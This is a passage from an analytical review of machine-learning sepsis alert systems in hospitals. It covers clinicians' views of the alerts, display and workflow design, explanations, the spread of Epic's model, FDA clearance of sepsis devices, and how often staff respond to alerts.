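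Some researchers asked clinicians what they wanted before a tool existed, and others interviewed people who had worked with a live system. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) took staff at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) through one clear and one ambiguous case of possible sepsis, then asked what a future alert should do. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, began their interviews four months after Sepsis Watch started at Duke. Henry and colleagues talked to staff at a community hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months.

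Surveys can collect clinicians' views closer to the moment of the alert. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (2019), Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues questioned Penn ward staff within six hours of each alert. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues adapted that questionnaire for COMPOSER in San Diego in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025). For *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact perceived usefulness* (2024), researchers added a score to simulated patient records and asked clinicians to work through the cases.

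In the table, "prescribers" are physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

| Study | Who answered | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvestri and colleagues | 6 nurses, 9 prescribers | A hypothetical alert | They wanted an alert they could trust and act on, and that did not interrupt them |
| Sandhu and colleagues | 8 rapid response nurses, 7 emergency physicians | Sepsis Watch | Nurses trusted it more than physicians did |
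| Henry and colleagues | 20 physicians and nurses | TREWS | They saw it as a partner and did not need to understand its calculations |
| Ginestra and colleagues | 180 nurses, 107 prescribers | 362 live alerts on wards | 42% of nurses and 16% of prescribers found the alert helpful |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 34 nurses, 80 prescribers | Live COMPOSER alerts | 38% found the alert useful, 39% were neutral and 23% did not find it useful |
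| Simulated-record study | 12 clinicians | A deterioration score in sepsis cases | They did not mention the score at first |

### News, but not too early

Staff at Penn learned little from most alerts. After responding to one, 24% of nurses and 13% of prescribers had found something new about the patient. More than half of each group said the alert had not changed their view of the patient's risk. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* reports a similar finding from a survey on Penn's previous warning system, in which staff considered the patient stable both before and after the alert in about 80% of cases. That figure is ambiguous, though, because an alert for a patient who still looks stable may be a false alarm or a correct warning given before the patient looks ill.

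Emergency physicians at Duke complained of being told what they already knew. One offered to bet that an order for blood cultures would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Clinicians get calls like this when a score picks up their own suspicion from the orders they place. The physicians said the ideal call would come after they had examined the patient but before they had diagnosed sepsis or finished the treatment steps, and that this timing was hard to achieve.

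An alert can also come too early. Duke's nurses found that physicians were reluctant to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, even though the purpose was to act before they became unstable. TREWS users wanted to confirm an alert by looking at the patient, and because of their feedback, the developers delayed alerts until there was a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably made the alerts more welcome, but it also shortened the warning time. The clinicians surveyed by Weissman and colleagues would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset, so clinicians are not against early treatment, but they seem to want to see the reason for it themselves.

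Clinicians often said that a sepsis alert would benefit somebody else. Duke's emergency physicians suggested residents, community hospitals with few resources and hospitals with a poor record on sepsis. A Penn prescriber in internal medicine suggested surgeons and subspecialists. Some Penn nurses thought the alert should go to prescribers, who may never see the patient on a night shift. They may all be right, since people who see sepsis every day have less to learn from an alert. But few experts like to say they need help, and interviews can't show which explanation is correct.

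### Help with the earlier steps of a diagnosis

A doctor who is given only a conclusion can do little except agree or disagree with it. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied how clinicians used an existing Epic sepsis module and concluded that it was not helpful. They divide a diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and making the decision. In their view, this module competes with the physician, and a better one would help with the steps before the decision.

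Their prototype, SepsisLab, shows the patient's likelihood of sepsis now and in the near future, with a range of uncertainty. It also suggests which missing laboratory tests would most narrow that range. If the estimate for a woman with a fever runs from 10% to 60% because nobody has measured her lactate, the display would recommend a lactate test. The result might narrow the range to 10–20%, which would give the doctor a reason to wait that a single score of 35% could not.

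This might also help with the "awareness deadlock" that Prasad and colleagues describe, in which an untested patient gets a low score and therefore stays untested. The evidence so far comes from six clinicians who tried the prototype and preferred it to the competitive arrangement. They were assessing the design's strengths and weaknesses, so their approval doesn't show that SepsisLab leads to faster or more accurate diagnoses. Suggesting more tests would also lead to more unnecessary testing.

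### An alert with something to do

At Penn, clinicians disliked alerts that displayed a list of abnormal vital signs and a question about whether they had considered sepsis. One prescriber admitted to repeatedly clicking "no suspected sepsis" to clear the screen. Silvestri and colleagues found broad agreement that an alert should lead to an action, such as closer monitoring, a repeat test, a sepsis protocol or antibiotics.

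Prescribers and nurses wanted help with different tasks. Prescribers wanted help choosing an antibiotic, including the patient's earlier antibiotics and culture results, any cancer or weakened immune system, and guidance on which drug would work without being broader than necessary. One suggested a reminder to reconsider the antibiotics after 24 hours. Nurses, who don't order antibiotics, talked about immediate care and getting the prescriber's attention. Some said an earlier alert had helped them argue for a patient.

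Many interviewees also wanted a number in plain language, such as an 80% chance of septic shock in the next 24 hours. One physician said that a risk of dying in hospital above 30% would make antibiotics more likely. Current models can't easily provide such numbers. ESM v2's scores are not probabilities, and most of its alerts are false. An accurate display would usually have to show something like "15% chance of sepsis", and nobody asked the interviewees how they would use a number like that.

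Duke instead replaced the continuous risk with colored cards for low, medium and high risk, to make the display quicker to read. The nurses liked the colors. A color is easier to act on than a number if the hospital has already decided what each color means, but it hides the difference between a patient just over a cutoff and one far above it.

Clinicians also want help with some decisions more than others. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five prescribers who considered a sepsis case were skeptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first fluids and the antibiotic for an uncomplicated infection. They were more open to it on later fluids, drugs to raise blood pressure and steroids. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes similar friction in intensive care when AI intervened in standard decisions. However, many participants in that study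 found cases straightforward even though the researchers had chosen them for their complexity. A tool that helped only when the clinician found the case hard would therefore give no advice in some cases where other clinicians would disagree about what to do.

Attaching an action to an alert does not guarantee that clinicians will take it. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* describes a hospital whose sepsis alert linked to an "advisor". Of the 80 trainees who knew about the alert, only nine had ever used the advisor. Poor training explains part of this, since 23 did not know they could open the advisor from the alert and 17 did not know it existed. Even if these groups don't overlap, about 30 trainees apparently knew about the advisor but had never used it.

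### Pop-ups, phone calls and lists

The Penn interviewees agreed that an alert should not block their work. They preferred a flag on the summary page or beside an abnormal lab value to a pop-up they had to answer before continuing. But *Evaluation of User-Interface Alert Displays for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Sepsis* (Long, Capan and colleagues, 2018) found that 43 nurses preferred pop-ups, provided that the alert followed a treatment protocol and concerned the patient's condition rather than regulations. The groups may have disagreed because the nurses were picturing rare, relevant pop-ups and the Penn interviewees were remembering frequent, useless ones.

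Clinicians can easily miss an alert that doesn't interrupt them. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes a test in an intensive care unit, where researchers sent real sepsis alerts through the record system and simulated ones by text page. Clinicians acknowledged 3% of the alerts in the record and 51% of the pages. The comparison is not entirely fair, because simulated alerts are easier to acknowledge when no patient needs care, but the gap is very large.

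Duke's phone calls show the same conflict. Physicians said they often ignored pop-ups but paid attention at once when a nurse called. They also described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when they contained nothing new. Nurses learned to discuss several patients in one call, avoid calling during shift changes, and mention something from the chart early so the physician knew they had read it. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call if the physician had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

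The nurses also sometimes delayed calling a physician while they waited for more results, even though the model could identify many patients within an hour of arrival. They were uneasy about phoning an unfamiliar physician to discuss a patient they had never seen, and several thought the conversation would be easier in person.

For some purposes, clinicians prefer a list of patients' scores to an alert. Participants in the simulated-record study thought a score was most useful in a list of many patients, where it could help them decide whom to see first. TREWS users in the emergency department used the system this way. The study participants also wanted to see how a patient's score had changed over time. A ranked list would suit the busy physician assistant in the simulations by Chan and colleagues, but it would help only if they looked at it.

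### Correct alerts that don't help, and wrong ones that do

Clinicians and analysts both want fewer false alarms, but they use the term differently. A Penn nurse objected to alerts for a patient whose pulse had reached 120 on getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. A Duke physician complained about calls on patients with chronic lung disease, and about two patients who went to intensive care without any call. An analyst would count these cases as false positives and misses. Other complaints fit neither category. A TREWS user recalled that the hospital's previous alert kept prompting for another lactate test after the physician had already ruled out sepsis.

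In the Penn survey, prescribers thought the patient had sepsis at the time of 40% of alerts, but they found only 16% of alerts helpful. Even if all the helpful alerts were among that 40%, the remaining 24%, or three in five of the alerts prescribers considered correct, did not seem helpful to them.

The nurses thought the patient had sepsis at 13% of alerts but found 42% of alerts helpful, so at least two-thirds of the helpful alerts concerned patients they did not believe to be septic. These alerts may have led a nurse to watch a patient more closely or talk to the doctor. A positive predictive value calculated from sepsis labels would count many of them as false positives.

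A hospital can't tell from accuracy figures how clinicians receive its alerts. It could add one question to the alert asking whether the information was new, although each extra question interrupts them further.

### Nurses and physicians, beginners and experts

Nurses and physicians differ most clearly where the nurse's job is to work with the tool. At Duke, the rapid response nurses used Sepsis Watch all shift, received figures on its success and enjoyed the investigative work, while the physicians received the phone calls. The two groups were therefore judging different experiences of the same model, and training more physicians would not make the calls less disruptive.

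The San Diego survey gives weaker evidence that nurses and prescribers view alerts differently. Ramesh and colleagues wrote in their preprint that nurses perceived more benefit from COMPOSER, but the difference between nurses and prescribers in how useful they found the alert could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449). The conclusion of the published version mentions only experience. At Penn, prescribers were more likely than nurses to think the patient had sepsis, while in San Diego nurses were more likely to have suspected it before the alert. The Penn patients were on wards and the San Diego patients were in emergency departments, where a nurse may see the patient first.

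Experience made a clearer difference. San Diego staff with five years' experience or less found the alert more useful than more experienced staff did, and were more likely to expect sepsis after seeing it. Among physicians, 14% of the less experienced said the alert had changed what they did, compared with none of the more experienced. This fits what the Duke physicians predicted about residents, but only about 60 of all 114 respondents were in the less experienced group, so the 14% is at most eight or nine physicians.

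Several TREWS users worried that people would let a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing patients. This matters for training because the beginners who have the most to gain from an alert are also the least experienced at noticing when it is wrong.

### Do clinicians need to see the reasons?

Clinicians often ask for explanations. Some Duke physicians wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient and asked nurses, who could not tell them. The Penn interviewees wanted to see which variables were behind a prediction. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026), 87.1% of the 445 physicians surveyed said that AI applications should be comprehensible to the doctors using them.

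The TREWS users were less concerned with how the model worked. None fully understood it, and some wrongly believed that it checked fixed thresholds, as the old alert did. They told Henry and colleagues that knowing the model's logic in an individual case would not change their decisions, and that they had little time to open the display showing which measurements mattered most. They relied on watching the system work, colleagues' recommendations and studies. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients used to test the model resembled the hospital's own.

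These positions can be reconciled, because a doctor can want evidence that a model works in general without wanting a chart for every alert. Participants in the simulated-record study asked for both the composition of the score and proof that someone had validated it. Clinicians may need explanations of a new or hypothetical tool until they have experience using it. The TREWS alerts also came only after organ dysfunction was visible, so clinicians could see much of the reason for an alert in the patient's condition.

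It is harder to establish whether an explanation improves decisions. A common display ranks the measurements that raised the score most, for instance a high pulse, then a low blood pressure. The ranking depends partly on the method used to produce it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of sepsis treatment advice in intensive care, warns that the choice of method can significantly change what people conclude from such a chart. The researchers chose a combination that gave shorter and more clinically sensible explanations than the alternatives. That is a reasonable design choice, but it makes a sensible-looking chart weak evidence that the score is right.

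A display of the factors behind a sepsis score would be most useful when it gave the doctor grounds to ignore the score. If the main contributor to a high score is "blood culture ordered", the doctor who ordered the culture can see that the alert reflects their own suspicion of infection. A good test would be to show clinicians the same cases with correct and incorrect scores, with and without the display, and count how often they rejected the incorrect scores. Asking whether they understood or liked the display would not show whether it helped them do this, because a persuasive display can increase confidence in a wrong score as much as in a right one.

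Other kinds of information may influence decisions more than a list of variables. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, showing what other clinicians had done in similar cases led many participants to doubt their first choice, especially when most of those clinicians had agreed. Pointing out unusual features of the case then helped participants revise their assessment. The paper proposes these effects as hypotheses for a quantitative test. Agreement among clinicians also doesn't guarantee that they chose the right treatment.

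Explanations can also make a tool seem like a threat to the doctor's professional role. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans and colleagues (2025) gave each of 292 people, mostly medical students, one of eight descriptions of a fictitious sepsis tool. The descriptions varied in whether the tool explained itself, how closely it fitted into the workflow and whether the doctor had to sign for its decisions. Explanations raised both trust (a coefficient of 0.51) and the sense of threat (0.35). Trust in turn reduced the sense of threat slightly (−0.14), so the extra trust offset only about a fifth of the extra threat (0.51 × 0.14 ≈ 0.07). Practicing doctors with a real tool might react differently.

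### Room to disagree

TREWS users accepted the system partly because it left the decision to them. They said that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but that they would follow their own judgment if they disagreed. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Participants in the simulated-record study described a similar attitude as "trust but verify". TREWS users did engage with the system, entering an evaluation for 89% of alerts across five hospitals.

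Clinicians worried that disagreeing with the tool might be held against them. Some TREWS users feared that regulators would use such systems to standardize care and push doctors to treat patients who did not need treatment. Early on at Duke, physicians asked nurses whether a call could expose them to a malpractice claim if they decided not to treat and the patient became septic. In Ackerhans's experiment, having to sign for the tool's decisions increased participants' sense of threat about as much as explanations did.

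Hospitals still have reasons to record when clinicians disagree with an alert. Staff could learn from cases in which a dismissed alert was followed by sepsis, and several Duke physicians asked for feedback on patients they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. TREWS users said such cases might convince them to act before symptoms appeared. But the record could also be used as evidence in court, so whether it is acceptable probably depends on who can see it.

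Clinicians can also have too much room to disagree with the score. One Duke nurse said they never argued with a physician who was not worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and the nurse had seen only a screen. This respects the physician's judgment, but the second check then works only if the physician is willing to reconsider unprompted.

### What would doctors give up?

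In interviews, clinicians list features they want from a sepsis score, but a hospital can't provide them all. Fewer alarms mean more missed cases, and later alerts are easier to verify but less useful. To set priorities, researchers have to ask clinicians which features they would give up to get others.

A German project called KI@work studied what clinicians want from a sepsis system. *User-Oriented Requirements for Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Sepsis* (Raszke, Giebel and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature review, expert interviews and five focus groups, three with physicians and two with other caregivers. The results informed a discrete choice experiment, in which physicians see two fictitious systems at a time and pick the one they prefer. Researchers can infer from these choices how important an explanation is to physicians without asking them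 directly.

In an invented example with two features, suppose the analysis shows that each ten-percentage-point increase in PPV adds 0.4 to a system's value and that an explanation adds 0.6.

| | PPV | Explanation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | Yes | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| System B | 30% | No | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 |

The project planned to use a logit model, the standard method for such data. In that model, the share of doctors who choose A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.4 − 1.2)), or about 55%. They would be evenly split if system B had a PPV of 35%. Doctors would give up 0.6 ÷ 0.4 × 10 = 15 percentage points of PPV to get an explanation. A developer could use a figure like this to decide between a simpler model that doctors can follow and a more accurate one that they can't.

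The survey went out between August and October 2024 to 7,475 physicians with intensive care experience, and 620 replied. Giebel and colleagues published the answers on attitudes in February 2026 but left out the choice experiment, and do not appear to have published its results since. According to the protocol, the team had hoped for 1,000 completed questionnaires so that it could compare subgroups. With far fewer, the experiment may still give a reasonable average, but it will be hard to tell how younger and older doctors, for example, differ.

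The physicians who wanted comprehensible AI also had a fairly positive attitude to AI overall, and 87.3% agreed that objective values alone are not always enough for a medical decision. Agreeing with such statements requires no trade-off. Having to choose between an explanation and fewer false alarms would teach both physicians and developers more about what physicians prioritize.

### From stated wishes to behavior

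The three interview studies and the simulated-record study together involved 62 people. Small samples are normal in this kind of research, where researchers look for the range of reasons people have and stop when further interviews add no new ones, but they can't show how common a view is. The samples were also unusual in ways that could matter. All 15 Penn interviewees had less than ten years of hospital experience, and 13 were between 25 and 34. In the German survey, 79% of physicians were over 50 and 92% held leadership positions.

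More than one of the studies also came from Penn. Some of Silvestri's interviewees remembered the alerts that earlier Penn surveys had found unpopular, so their dislike of interruptions partly reflects their experience at one hospital. At Duke, four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and several of the researchers were named as inventors of the model. In San Diego, COMPOSER's team used chat messages to invite colleagues to take part. People may criticize a tool less when its developers ask for their opinion.

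Only 30% of Penn's prescribers returned the first questionnaire, and 16% of those, about 17 people, found the alert helpful. Busy staff may have ignored both the alert and the survey. The share among all prescribers could be anywhere from 5%, if no nonrespondents found the alert helpful, to 75%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 16% is much less certain than it looks.

Clinicians can also use a score less or more than their comments about it suggest. Those in the simulated-record study gave detailed advice on how to display a score, but they worked through their first case from the clinical data without mentioning it. They discussed the score in later cases only after the interviewers asked about it. At Duke, physicians who distrusted a Sepsis Watch result said they still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

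## Why are some models used and others ignored?

A sepsis model can help only if managers switch it on and clinicians act on its alerts. One group may accept a model that the other doesn't, because managers may never see its alerts and clinicians may never see a study of its accuracy. Hundreds of hospitals switched on Epic's model, but staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts.

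### How a weak model reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals in total, were running ESM v2 in August 2025. More than 100 organizations still used v1, almost three years after v2 came out.

Epic's v1 model had 170 customers in 2021, when the Michigan researchers reported that it missed two-thirds of septic patients. Four years later, at least 195 organizations used v1 or v2, assuming none used both. Epic may have counted customers and organizations differently, but the criticism does not seem to have driven many customers away.

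The most likely reason a hospital uses a particular model is that it came with the record system. Such a model runs where the data already are, its alerts appear in the chart nurses already have open, and the hospital already has a contract with the supplier. To use an outside model, a hospital has to connect new software to its records and maintain the connection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 79% of the US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had models from their record developer.

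*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* estimates how much the supplier matters. Hospitals with a leading record vendor were 20.6 percentage points more likely to use machine learning than similar hospitals with other vendors. Membership of a health system made an even larger difference, at 26.8 points. One decision at a head office can switch a model on in eight hospitals, which helps explain how ESM v2 spread so far through so few organizations. (These estimates cover every kind of prediction, including who will miss an appointment, so they are only a rough guide to sepsis models.)

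Accuracy could hardly have influenced the early purchases, because Epic released v1 before any outside test appeared. Daily use did not expose the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a model performs across a whole population. They are even less likely to notice the cases it misses, because a missed case produces no alert.

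### Pressure to screen

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis, and Wong and colleagues attribute the broad uptake of automated tools to this advice. The advice explains why hospitals wanted screening but not why they chose Epic's model, since a nurse can also screen with a NEWS2 chart. The campaign's 2026 guidelines add a reason to want a model, because the deadline for antibiotics now depends on how probable sepsis is. But ESM v2's scores are not probabilities, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before using them to set that deadline.

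The SEP-1 quality measure creates a different incentive, because hospitals have to report their results and many do badly. Sandhu and colleagues cite a figure that 49% of patients get appropriate care. A hospital can improve its SEP-1 results by making sure staff finish treating patients whose sepsis they have already recognized. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered cultures is useless as a prediction, but a quality manager may still value it as a reminder. This may be one reason hospitals kept v1 despite its late alerts.

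Cost also favors Epic's built-in model. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 articles about eight families of sepsis models that hospitals had put into use. It lists the cost of infrastructure, staff time and maintenance among the barriers. The median time between publication of a model's development and publication of a study of its use was three years, and the longest was seven. Few community hospitals can spend that long on one alert. Their realistic alternative to Epic's model was probably a paper score, which helps explain why they switched Epic's model on.

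### Who tests a model locally

Many hospitals use predictive models that they have not tested on their own patients. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes a University of Minnesota analysis, led by Paige Nong, of a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias (whether a model works less well for some groups of patients). By these figures, about a quarter of the responding hospitals (39% of 65%) used models without testing their accuracy locally.

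Among hospitals using machine learning, the share that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning*. In 2024, 58.1% also evaluated or monitored models after switching them on.

However, a "yes" in this survey is weak evidence. One person answers for the whole hospital, and the published percentages don't distinguish a six-month silent run from a quick look at old records. They also don't show whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

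Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Nong warns that rural hospitals and others with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which developers may have designed for very different patients. The hospitals that most need a local test are therefore the least likely to run one. Small hospitals also take longer to see enough septic patients for a test, so money would solve only part of the problem.

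### What the FDA has authorized

A regulator could do some of the testing that small hospitals can't. When the FDA authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024, it created a new category of medical device for such software and set conditions for every later product in the category. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

- test the software on representative patients whose data it did not use for training
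- publish the results in the labeling, including any groups of patients for whom the software may work less well
- show that the intended users can interpret the output correctly
- monitor performance after sale and tell users how the software is currently performing

A hospital that bought version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 had no such guarantees. They would have addressed much of the Michigan researchers' complaint that performance data were confidential.

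Prenosis's chief executive told MedTech Dive that many clinicians don't trust AI products and that the company wanted to counter this by getting the FDA's validation first. Authorization could plausibly increase trust, but a doctor who doubts an alert usually wants to know whether it is right about the patient in front of them, and authorization can't establish that.

The ImmunoScore is authorized only for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared a product that monitors all patients, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device (FDA, 2026). Bayesian Health developed TREWS with Johns Hopkins. The device uses 115 measurements and other items from the patient's record and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag. The FDA received the application on March 6, 2025, so the review took almost 14 months (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*,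 2026).

The company tested the device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer screened out the patients with no sign of sepsis, and physicians then decided which of the remaining patients had it and when it began.

| Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) | Goal set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters flagged within 24 hours of onset | 79.4% (74.2–84.6) | Lower limit above 80% |
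| Other encounters left unflagged | 89.5% (88.8–90.2) | Lower limit above 80% |
| Flags that were correct | 11.7% (10.0–13.2) | None stated |

The device missed its sensitivity goal, but the FDA cleared it, citing the totality of its performance. The legal test was whether the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and the FDA compared it with the ImmunoScore. The comparison is loose because the ImmunoScore gives a single result on request for patients about ten times as likely to have sepsis. The FDA accounted for the difference in patients when it judged the device's lower positive predictive value acceptable.

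Flags up to 24 hours after onset also counted as correct, so the 79.4% does not show how often the device gives an early warning. Only one flag in nine was correct. The PPV rises to about 19% if each patient is counted once, since the device flagged 185 septic patients in time and 784 patients without sepsis. This is within the range that Wong and colleagues found for ESM v2, although the Bayesian device caught more cases (79% compared with 60%). The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis and timed the alerts differently.

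Bayesian Health reports in its press release, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (Health IT Outcomes), that physicians confirmed one in three cases. This result comes from the earlier TREWS study and is more favorable than the FDA's figures. A hospital that wants to know how many alerts its staff will have to check should use the FDA's figures.

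### Does Epic's model need clearance?

The same press release calls the device the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get FDA clearance, and says that such tools have historically been outside FDA oversight. If that is right, the most widely used sepsis model in the United States has never had FDA review.

The FDA's current position suggests that it should have. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria, set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

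1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes ordinary medical information about a patient.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA guidance classifies software as a device if it analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and then alerts a health professional. Such software fails the third or fourth criterion for being excluded from the device category because it points to a specific diagnosis and the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information.

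ESM v2 fits this description closely when it sends alerts. However, in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 town hall, an official said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. The FDA also does not intend to enforce its rules against software that gives a single risk score, if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A vendor might therefore argue that a list of scores, with no alarm, gives staff enough time to think. That would be hard to argue for sepsis, where staff may have an hour to give antibiotics.

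The guidance is not binding and does not remove any product from the market. Hospitals can now choose a cleared continuous monitor, but clearance will probably influence purchases only modestly as long as hospitals can keep using the uncleared model in their record system.

### How clinicians responded to TREWS

The largest study of clinicians' responses to a sepsis model examined TREWS at two academic and three community hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. After an alert, a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant could open a page in the patient's record and enter whether they thought the patient had sepsis at that moment. Clinicians did so for 89% of the patients with an alert, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

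The researchers also used a computed label to decide afterwards who had sepsis. The table combines the two judgments. (The figures marked "about" follow from the published percentages.)

| Clinician's evaluation | Sepsis by the later label | No sepsis by the later label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Not confirmed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

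Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71% of the patients labeled as having it and about a quarter of the others, so they were not confirming every alert automatically. But half of the patients they confirmed were labeled as not having sepsis. Some of these patients may have had early sepsis that treatment stopped, some may have been mislabeled, and some clinicians may have agreed with the alert too readily. The data can't separate these explanations, so a confirmation rate is not a reliable substitute for PPV.

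To find out what predicted a response, the researchers looked at 3,775 septic patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and got antibiotics within a day after it. For 80% of them, someone evaluated the alert within three hours. The strongest predictors concerned the clinician:

- Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely to respond in time than others.
- Clinicians who had recently evaluated another alert were also 22% more likely to respond.
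- Responses were more likely between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m.
- Responses were less likely if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.
- A large number of admissions made no clear difference.
- Clinicians responded more often for patients over 70, but no other patient characteristic mattered significantly.

The finding about recent use could mean that practice builds trust, in which case training with simulated alerts would help. It could also mean that some people always answer alerts and others never do. The findings on workload match those of the New York study of reminders in primary care. Both studies suggest that a hospital can get more responses by sending fewer alerts, even if its staff stay just as busy.

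Patients' characteristics mattered more once a clinician had opened the alert. Among 2,463 septic patients whose alerts were evaluated promptly and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians dismissed 712 alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked the typical symptoms or was very ill in other ways. They were also more likely to do so in the evening and at night, perhaps because dismissing an alert is quicker than completing the sepsis paperwork.

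A second opinion should be most valuable for these patients, because their sepsis is hard to recognize. But dismissing the page was not always a mistake, because doctors were asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. A doctor who said no at noon may have been right about a patient who became septic at six.

Explanations differ for why staff responded to TREWS. Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, quotes Albert Wu, one of the TREWS researchers, who said that most earlier systems were wrong much more often than right and that their false alarms undermined confidence. An adviser to the American Medical Association pointed instead to the researchers' suggestion that showing clinicians what had triggered each alert helped. But in interviews at one of the hospitals, users said they had little time to open the display, which casts some doubt on that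 suggestion.

How the hospitals introduced TREWS probably mattered too. At each one, the team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of past cases, without changing the model. Educators met the clinicians, worked out how the alert would fit into their routine and recruited respected colleagues to promote it. The alerts ran silently while engineers checked how many there would be, and then some staff tried them before the rest did. A hospital that switches on a vendor's model with the recommended threshold skips nearly all of these steps.

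### Duke's sepsis nurses

Sandhu and colleagues explain that at Duke, rapid response nurses elsewhere in the hospital used a tablet app to watch every patient in the emergency department, so the response did not depend on who happened to open the chart. The department has about 80,000 visits a year. The app had cards for low, medium and high risk, and a black card for patients who already met the sepsis criteria.

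For each patient with a black or high-risk card, a nurse read the chart and phoned the senior emergency physician. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse helped make sure the team ordered and completed each treatment step, then kept checking and called again if something was missing. One physician compared the nurses to air traffic controllers who gather information and pass it to the right people.

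With this arrangement, one person was responsible for every high-risk patient, and the emergency staff did not have to watch for alerts. Nurses could also screen out poor alerts before they interrupted anyone. This may matter more than small differences in accuracy, because a physician can close a pop-up without reading it but will usually answer a colleague.

Duke's practice of having rapid response nurses call physicians also had weak points. A physician could be out of reach for an hour or two during a resuscitation. After taking the call, the physician still had to find the resident and the bedside nurse, who could be anywhere in the department. Duke had trained the nurses extensively in person but told the physicians about the program in meetings and by email, so many physicians did not know at first who was calling or why.

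Duke already had a rapid response team. A small hospital without one would have to hire staff for it, which could easily cost more than the software.

### What the published deployments have in common

Van der Vegt and colleagues found little information on whether staff used the models. Only three of the eight families of models had a published figure for the share of alerts that clinicians responded to: 89% for TREWS, 77% to 84% for the Mayo Clinic's "sepsis sniffer", and 100% for Robot Laura, a Brazilian system. Typical response rates are probably lower, because hospitals whose staff ignored a model have little reason to publish that.

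The most common barriers to use were a lack of trust, alert fatigue, and clinicians dismissing alerts because they saw no sign that the patient was getting worse. The most common aid was frequent communication with staff about the model, during and after the trial. Other common aids were involving clinicians in the design, making regular improvements, recruiting clinical champions, and offering test versions for training.

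About 90% of the barriers and aids were not specific to sepsis, so a hospital can also learn from its experience with other alerts. But the list doesn't prove what works. Duke and Johns Hopkins supplied 80% of the reported aids, and both wrote at length about their own projects. Without similar accounts of failed deployments, nobody can tell whether they also had champions and newsletters.

### Does accuracy predict use?

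Accuracy had almost nothing to do with hospitals' decisions to use v1, at least in the years when they had little way of knowing how accurate it was. The model spread widely despite its poor results. The evidence on whether accuracy affects clinicians' use is more mixed.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Response to alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's model at one health system, 2023 | Not reported there; PPV of 12% for v1 in Michigan | 13% acknowledged |
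| TREWS at five hospitals | PPV of 25%, sensitivity of 82% | 89% evaluated |
| COMPOSER in two emergency departments | PPV of 21% in an earlier test | About 94% answered |
| Mayo Clinic's sepsis sniffer | Specificity of 80% in use, down from 96% | 77–84% responded to |

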